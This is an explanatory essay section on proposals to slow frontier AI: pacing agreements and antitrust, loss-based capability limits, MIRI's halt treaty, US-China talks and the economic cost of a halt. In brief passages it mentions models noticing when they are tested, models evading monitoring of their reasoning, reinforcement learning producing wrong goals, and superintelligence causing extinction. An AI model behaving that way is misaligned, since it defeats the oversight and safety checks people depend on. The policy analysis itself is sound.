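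On September 18, within a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve competing products more slowly. The alleged victims are paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Stan notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not accuse the companies of inventing the danger. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they did so deliberately.

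To collect damages, the subscribers would have to show that the agreement harmed them, which is difficult if the products kept improving at an increasing rate. The case could still discourage the companies from making a firmer agreement, which would be easier to challenge in court.

A statute requiring developers to stop at a specified level of capability would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This argument is more convincing for sharing test results than for agreeing on when to train the next model.

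### Who would profit from a slowdown

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some supporters of stricter regulation of AI companies were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

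Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing down together could also raise profits directly. Developers spend heavily on each new model mainly because their rivals do, and if they all agreed to wait, they could keep charging for their existing models.

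According to a reply from Anthropic's side, recorded in The Code, the company tries to propose rules that hold back the leaders and help smaller competitors. It supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. Anthropic prefers a version of pacing that would limit the very best models and not companies that are catching up.

A pacing rule's effect on the leading company's advantage depends on whether it limits total capability or yearly gains. Suppose the leader's best model scores 150 on a capability measure and a competitor's scores 140. A ceiling of 155 lets the leader gain 5 points and the competitor 15, so the lead can disappear. A limit of 5 points of improvement a year lets the leader keep its 10-point lead for as long as the rule lasts.

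Amodei's second step refers to limits on the rate of progress, and he writes that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements give critics grounds for suspicion. A ceiling would be more consistent with Anthropic's reply and better evidence of good faith than any account of the company's motives. An antitrust exemption limited to a ceiling that the government approves and enforces would also leave the companies much less room for ordinary collusion than the broad exemption they requested.

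### How to measure the pace

Companies can't keep to a common limit without a common measurement. Existing laws use the number of operations in training, but this measure looks inadequate. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The three American state laws apply only to models above that number, so they appear to miss some of the most capable models in the world.

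Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in November. Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from those before it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and training reinforces the behavior that earned a reward.

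Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. At one half, the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is exp(loss), which is 4 for the first model and 2 for the second, and lower is better on both scales.

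Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and publishes OpenAI's figures so that developers can begin to compare theirs. He expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He also expects current safety checks to work less well at that level, because models will notice more often that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

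The limit would end when researchers reach the milestone, which suits the purpose of pacing better than a fixed number of months would. If they never reached it, the companies would have to keep the limit permanently or break their promise.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 1.4 on an average word. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.47. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix most of the problem if everyone used the same test text.

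Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's loss curve in return, but he doesn't think loss is enough by itself. His first objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

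Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a more ordinary change to the training data was cheating.

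Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model with the wrong goals. The model that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin learned its mistaken goal this way. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practice tasks for rewards, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

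Kaplan would also measure how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the danger Amodei describes, but it is also the hardest to measure, as METR's experience shows. Kaplan suggests combining these measurements with Amodei's proposed waiting period, during which a company would not use its newest internal models to develop stronger ones.

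Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favor a limit on loss despite its faults, mainly because companies could improve the standard once it existed. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without the slowdown. A waiting period would have a similar effect, since capable models would accumulate while nobody used them for research. They argue that this would make a slowdown harmful only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighed the benefit of the time already gained. They would also limit progress in training methods, though inspectors would find that much harder to check than a numerical limit.

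### Whether anything had slowed by December

Neither of the two best sources of evidence shows a slowdown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall through all of Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, in about seven weeks, so a limit would work only if the loss were measured often.

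The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so some of this acceleration may reflect a growing emphasis on programming. Loss falling seven times as fast also doesn't mean that models gain abilities seven times as fast.

METR's assessment of Anthropic measures ability more directly. It concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The public evidence is Anthropic's index of ability, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

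The size of the acceleration is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly clear that there was one. The evaluators left Anthropic less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, too soon for any change of plans to affect a finished model. It is also unclear what would have produced a slowdown, since the companies were still discussing how to measure a limit when Kaplan wrote in December.

### What an extra year or two might buy

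Amodei claims that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to advance alignment. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct.

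Some evidence suggests that time with these models is valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in alignment, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing power. But their result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result is promising for safety research, though nobody has shown how much a year of such work would lower the chance of catastrophe.

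Amodei's claim only needs to be partly true for the slowdown to be worthwhile. He hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a two-year slowdown delays treatments that would have prevented half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, 31 million more people die each year than would have with the treatments. Over two years that is 62 million people, or about 0.8 percent of everyone alive, so the slowdown has to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost. If the risk is 25 percent, Amodei's 2025 figure for things going very badly, safety work has to remove about one thirtieth of it. If the risk is 1 percent, it has to remove more than three quarters, which is much harder to believe. People who think the danger is small can therefore reasonably reject the plan without doubting that alignment research is useful.

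Gaining that much time would also require a large slowdown. If critical capabilities are one year away at the present pace, halving the pace gains one year, and cutting it by two thirds gains two. By METR's central estimate, halving the pace would only return Anthropic to its speed of 2024 and 2025, which few people considered slow.

Developers who stay outside the agreement limit the gain further. Suppose one of them is six months behind and continues at full speed while the leaders go at half speed. It catches up after a year and reaches the critical level six months after that, so the world gains six months instead of twelve. However much the leaders slow down, they can't gain more time than their lead over the nearest developer who doesn't, unless that developer has been advancing partly by copying them.

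## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Pacing AI development gains little time if one capable developer stays outside the agreement. The most disruptive proposal in AI safety would therefore bind every country and stop the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades. The most detailed version is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades.

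### Why its supporters reject milder measures

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Nobody can read a finished model's goals or correct them by hand. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone before they could fix the mistake.

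In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's draft treaty and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, so the case for the treaty doesn't require Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. They doubt that a licensing agency would help, because regulators don't know how to make a superintelligence safe either. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

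Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger before stopping, because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everything people do with it as well as the training of new ones.

This is a good argument for stopping early, if the world stops at all. Whether only a long halt would work depends on how hard alignment is. MIRI doubts that AI can do much of the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy. Claude agents have outperformed human researchers on one alignment problem, which is some evidence against this pessimism.

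### What the draft says

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body under it would run the inspections and could tighten the limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
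| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would start at one hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took three times as many operations to train as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

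Under the draft, owners would also have 120 days to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster just under the limit could hardly break the training ban. Companies could keep their data centers, but inspectors would check what the chips were doing. One method is to slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If the inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

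The coalition would track new AI chips from the factory onward. This looks feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither the AI chips nor the equipment to make them.

Limits on chips and training would weaken if researchers kept finding better methods, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover work that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that might be hiding forbidden research. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers,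 so officials could realistically keep track of many of them.

A country suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Members could respond to a proven threat from any country, including one that never signed, with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. To leave the treaty, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

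The inspection clause is seriously flawed because a surprise inspection needs the council's consensus. While the United States and China are the only members, each could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modeled the clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it. Negotiators could copy that rule once the council had more members. Until then, the two countries would have to rely on their own spies and on the threat of force.

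### What people would keep and lose

Most people would notice little at first. Existing chatbots could keep running, and the draft encourages narrow AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and similar work. Someone with a few gaming computers would face no inspection.

Existing general models would gradually fall behind, because developers could update them but not improve them much. Patients would also have to wait for any cure that needs a more capable general model, which is the drawback Bostrom emphasizes.

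The draft treaty would end private control of large computing clusters. A university department with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to register them and let inspectors see how it used them. The draft would also forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. That ban would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether it had that right.

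Ordinary electronics might also improve more slowly, since factories make some smartphone chips with the same processes as AI chips. Investors would lose much of what they have spent on data centers for future models, and MIRI accepts this cost to financial markets.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a much shorter and more demanding text. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the text asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control and the public strongly supports it.

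The supporters came from across the political spectrum. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names both men, along with former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Meghan, Duchess of Sussex. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* adds former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen, and several AI researchers based in China. Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025.

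The statement doesn't say how to enforce the ban or who would decide when the conditions had been met. Polls could measure public support, but experts disagree so widely about the danger that they may never reach a scientific consensus. Signing one sentence is also much easier than supporting foreign inspectors and air strikes, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for MIRI's treaty.

### Cheating and better algorithms

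Satellites and power records make the largest data centers hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. But 1,000 H100s are enough to break the treaty. They would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford, and would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than two weeks. In a year they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the limit.

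Better algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations today. The technical body could keep the same protection by lowering the limits, but it would then have to monitor anything more powerful than a fifth of an H100, which is roughly the power of a good gaming computer. The treaty could therefore last for decades only if the ban on research worked.

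In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, concludes that limits on computing power could hold for a few years, and perhaps somewhat longer, but doubts that a halt could last several decades. He calculates that at recent rates of progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers need chips for their experiments. But satellites can't detect algorithmic research, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years after signing a treaty that banned such programs. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary in itself".

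The draft lets existing models keep running because, in November 2025, they didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, METR estimated that AI was causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A country could now use a permitted model in a registered data center to invent better training methods. Countries signing a treaty today would have to supervise how people use the strongest existing models or withdraw those models. Scher and colleagues accept that such control would be more invasive than the monitoring they propose.

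### Whether rivals would want to cheat

In the example of two racing companies, each did better by racing whatever the other did. Carlsmith argues that the choice may be more hopeful for two countries that take extinction seriously. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, your country does better by rushing too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the danger to your own people from 10 percent to 50 percent, and dominating the world that survives may not be worth that risk.

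Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither wants to abandon the stag as long as the other stays. With these incentives, inspections only have to convince each government that the other is holding back, which is easier than overcoming a constant temptation to cheat. But if one government assumes the other will cheat, it can start a race that neither wanted.

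Carlsmith accepts that the argument fails if one leader thinks the danger is tiny, because that leader would rush ahead whatever the other did. A treaty would therefore need both governments to take the danger seriously, and Scher and colleagues say that in 2025 neither was worried enough to agree to one.

### How long to stop, and how to start again

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. Its conditions for lifting the ban include years of success in solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects the biological versions of that plan to take more than a decade. He would rather have AI do alignment research under supervision, in which case a halt of a few years could be valuable.

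He also estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much future generations count. He bases this range on the risk of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which might be about 0.1 percent a year, and on the share of people who die each year, about 0.75 percent. He thinks safety research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The threat from engineered viruses could also grow during a halt, which would make waiting more dangerous.

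*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that capabilities could jump almost overnight when a halt ends and developers can use all their chips, and that a longer pause makes the jump larger. If the stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, the first new training run could be 32 times as large as before the halt. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting the council cap chip production. Governments could also lift the limits one step at a time, as Carlsmith recommends, but that wouldn't help if the treaty collapsed.

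Approving each step would create another difficulty, because inspectors can't judge whether the next American model is safe without knowing how its developer trains it. If some inspectors come from China, American officials will assume that Beijing learns those methods too and could use them in a secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead in AI.

### Power in the hands of the enforcer

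The draft gives two governments a great deal of power over everyone else. They could define which research is illegal, approve or refuse large training runs, and amend the treaty without the other members' consent. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also say that narrow powers and public reporting could limit abuse.

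This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If they can't, or if superintelligence is decades away, the powers created by the treaty become a larger part of the danger. Carlsmith considers concentrating power the most important way that restraint could do more harm than good. He worries most about plans in which one country enforces the rules through military superiority, or in which all advanced AI development moves into a single project.

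He also thinks restraint would backfire if democracies gave up their lead and an authoritarian country used AI to gain lasting dominance. A clumsy attempt at restraint could set the public against AI safety without making anyone safer. He still supports serious work on restraint, especially on being able to stop quickly if the evidence becomes more alarming.

The threat of force is hardest to justify when the target has nuclear weapons. If Russia refused to join and built large data centers, bombing them could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as such a war, but a government that thinks the risk from AI is 1 percent would not risk a nuclear war to stop the data centers.

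### What the United States and China have put in writing

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments published short commitments on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's new name for AI in general.

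The quoted wording does not limit training, chips or research. It is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep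 humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The two governments have taken one early step, a hotline, which MIRI lists among the preparations they could make before any treaty. They have not begun the next steps, such as telling each other where their large data centers are.

### Why the ozone treaty held

Countries have previously accepted economic costs to prevent a shared danger. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Later amendments ended nearly all CFC production, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

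Countries kept to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting gases, partly because it benefited those paying for it more than it cost them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The cuts would have been worthwhile even if the United States had acted alone. A few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join.

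Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018, they reported that the air contained more of one banned gas than official production figures could account for. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

MIRI's plan for chips has some of the ozone treaty's advantages. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to them. But narrow AI is only a partial substitute for more capable general models, and a country that halted alone would gain little safety. The ban on research resembles the ozone treaty least, because a better training method can spread around the world without releasing anything measurable into the atmosphere.

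## What a two-year halt would do to the economy

A halt to frontier AI development would cost far more than the ozone treaty did, and some opponents think it would wreck the economy. In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He also put AI's share of growth in the first quarter at 75 percent (Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). Other estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about an eighth to more than nine tenths.

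### How much growth rests on AI

AI accounts for a much smaller share of the economy than of its growth. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that spending on AI data centers and the equipment inside them was about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, attributes all computer purchases above the pre-2023 trend to AI, so a surge in purchases of office computers would also raise the figure.

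Companies' spending plans suggest a larger share. The investment firm Apollo expected the big cloud companies to invest $646 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of GDP (Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). By May, Morgan Stanley was forecasting $805 billion for the top five (Suresh 2026, *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*), or about 2.5 percent of GDP. But these totals include land, foreign data centers and equipment unrelated to AI.

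A small part of the economy can account for much of its growth. If an economy grows from $100 to $102 while AI investment rises from $1 to $2, AI investment is about 2 percent of the economy but accounts for half of the growth.

Sacks's 75 percent comes from adding up official categories of business investment. In the first quarter, according to the economics blog MishTalk, information processing equipment added 0.83 percentage points to growth, software 0.51 and research and development 0.18. These total 1.52 points, and the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.0 percent. But the categories also cover payroll software and drug companies' research, and the sum doesn't subtract imports.

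GDP measures what a country produces. If an American company pays $100 for a server with $70 of imported parts, statisticians add $100 for investment and subtract $70 for imports, so GDP rises by $30. If a halt cancelled the order, American GDP would fall by $30 and foreign suppliers would lose $70 in sales.

Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), make this adjustment in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computer equipment. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), this leaves 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's growth, which officials had by then revised to 2.1 percent. AI's share is therefore about 35 percent, less than half of Sacks's figure. In the last quarter of 2025, the same kinds of spending added 0.75 points before imports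 were subtracted and only 0.14 points after.

Adjusting for imports makes a large difference in the third quarter of 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the first estimate, investment in computers grew at a rate of 37.4 percent, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). But the economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as AI investment added.

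Estimates for 2025 differ for the same reason. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) attributes nearly 92 percent of growth in the first half of that year to AI investment. The asset manager PIMCO estimates that AI contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the same half-year, and could have added about twice as much if the equipment had been made domestically. Pantheon Macroeconomics gives the lowest figure, 0.3 points of the 2.5 percent average growth in the first three quarters.

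Estimates of the AI boom's contribution to growth also depend on the comparison used. Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global attribute 80 percent of the growth in private American demand in early 2025 to data centers and other high-tech spending, but find that GDP was only about 0.5 percent larger than it would have been if such spending had followed its earlier trend. The second figure is a better measure of what the boom added, because companies would have bought some computers and software without it.

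Shearing (2026), in *AI now a key driver of growth*, estimates that AI accounted for about a third of American growth in the year to mid-2026. This agrees with the Fed economists' figure for the first quarter and is probably the best single estimate. In November, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, gave a higher estimate, saying AI investment had added 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

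Investment figures also leave out the effect of share prices on consumption. Shareholders tend to spend more when share prices rise. Chinn's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026) cites an estimate that rising wealth produced about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. AI companies account for only part of that wealth, but a halt would lower their share prices the most.

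### Would stopping AI stop the economy?

Even if AI provided 75 percent of growth, an economy growing at 2 percent would still grow by 0.5 percent without it. Sacks would have a better argument if he meant that a halt would also eliminate existing investment. Subtracting AI's 0.73 points from first-quarter growth leaves about 1.4 percent. If all AI infrastructure spending, which is 0.8 percent of GDP, then fell to zero within a year, and half of it had gone to imports, growth would drop to about 1 percent.

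If the entire $805 billion of spending stopped, and all of it would have gone to American goods and labor, GDP would shrink by about 1.1 percent, less than half of its fall in 2009. This is an extreme case for direct spending, but it leaves out the damage from falling share prices.

Sacks also equates stopping AI progress with stopping AI. Under most proposed halts, customers could keep using existing models, and companies would still need data centers to run them. While still in office, he made the narrower and much more defensible claim that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, as Asianet Newsable reported.

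### One investor's model

An investor who wanted to know how a pause would affect share prices, and how strongly people would oppose it, posted a model on LessWrong. The model is one person's work, and its exact results depend on assumptions the investor admits are fairly arbitrary. It is still useful for showing where the losses might fall and which assumptions matter.

In the model, an international agency drastically limits AI development at the start of 2028, and people expect development to resume in 2030. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. Some of the idle chips are used to serve customers, because computing power becomes cheaper. After the halt, regulation keeps progress at half the speed it would otherwise have.

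The investor also assumes that financial markets in 2028 would expect GDP growth to rise to 30 percent a year by 2040 if nobody stopped AI. On these assumptions, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately loses 27.8 percent of its value, or about $20 trillion.

| Sector | Value before the halt | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
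| Largest cloud and internet companies | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the index | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The index recovers about $7 trillion within a year, more than half of it in companies outside AI. Shares in these companies fall at first because frightened investors sell shares of all kinds, and some who borrowed to buy shares have to sell. Frontier developers' shares hardly recover, since the halt blocks their main business.

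The investor then varied one assumption at a time. The table gives the immediate fall in the index.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to growth | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| How much of AI's value needs new training runs | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| How strict regulation is after the halt | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| How fast computing power can grow | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
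| Length of the halt (one, two or four years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| How many easy uses of AI remain | 27.1% | 27.8% | 28.4% |

Changing the first two assumptions together widens the range to between 18.9 and 35.9 percent. The length of the halt has little effect. A four-year halt costs shareholders about two percentage points more than a one-year halt, while stricter regulation afterwards costs them almost six points more than lenient regulation. Shareholders in this model lose mainly because they expect AI progress to be permanently slower.

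The range of results looks too narrow because every version uses the same extraordinary growth forecast. In that forecast, AI revenue without a halt rises from $350 billion in 2025 to about $200 trillion in 2040, more than the world now produces in a year. If markets in 2028 expect much less growth, investors will have less to lose from a halt. But the model also assumes that share prices before the halt are not a bubble. If they are, a halt could set off a larger fall, though some of that fall would have happened anyway.

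The results also include an implied loss of about $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value, although the four AI sectors in the table are worth $37 trillion. The sector losses can't follow directly from the $840 trillion figure, which is another reason to treat 27.8 percent as a rough illustration.

### How markets took the call for a slowdown

A small test of how investors would react came on September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for pacing. The S&P 500 fell 0.48 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 0.56 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

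Chipmakers' shares fell, while those of some other large technology companies rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-morning Nvidia had fallen more than 3 percent, and Intel, AMD and Marvell between 5 and 6 percent. Alphabet had gained almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, but Amazon was down about 1.6 percent.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that companies that spend heavily on AI might gain if progress slowed, because they could stop building data centers and collect the income from those they already had. Amazon's cash flow rose in a similar way when it cut back warehouse construction after the pandemic. Nvidia could not do the same, because its revenue comes from its customers' spending on data centers.

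In the investor's model, the same large companies lose a third of their value. Both views could be right, because a slowdown might save Microsoft money for a year or two, while a halt followed by lasting regulation would also take away the growth it was building for. But the model's published results emphasize lost revenue and don't show how much companies would save on construction, so the model may overstate their losses.

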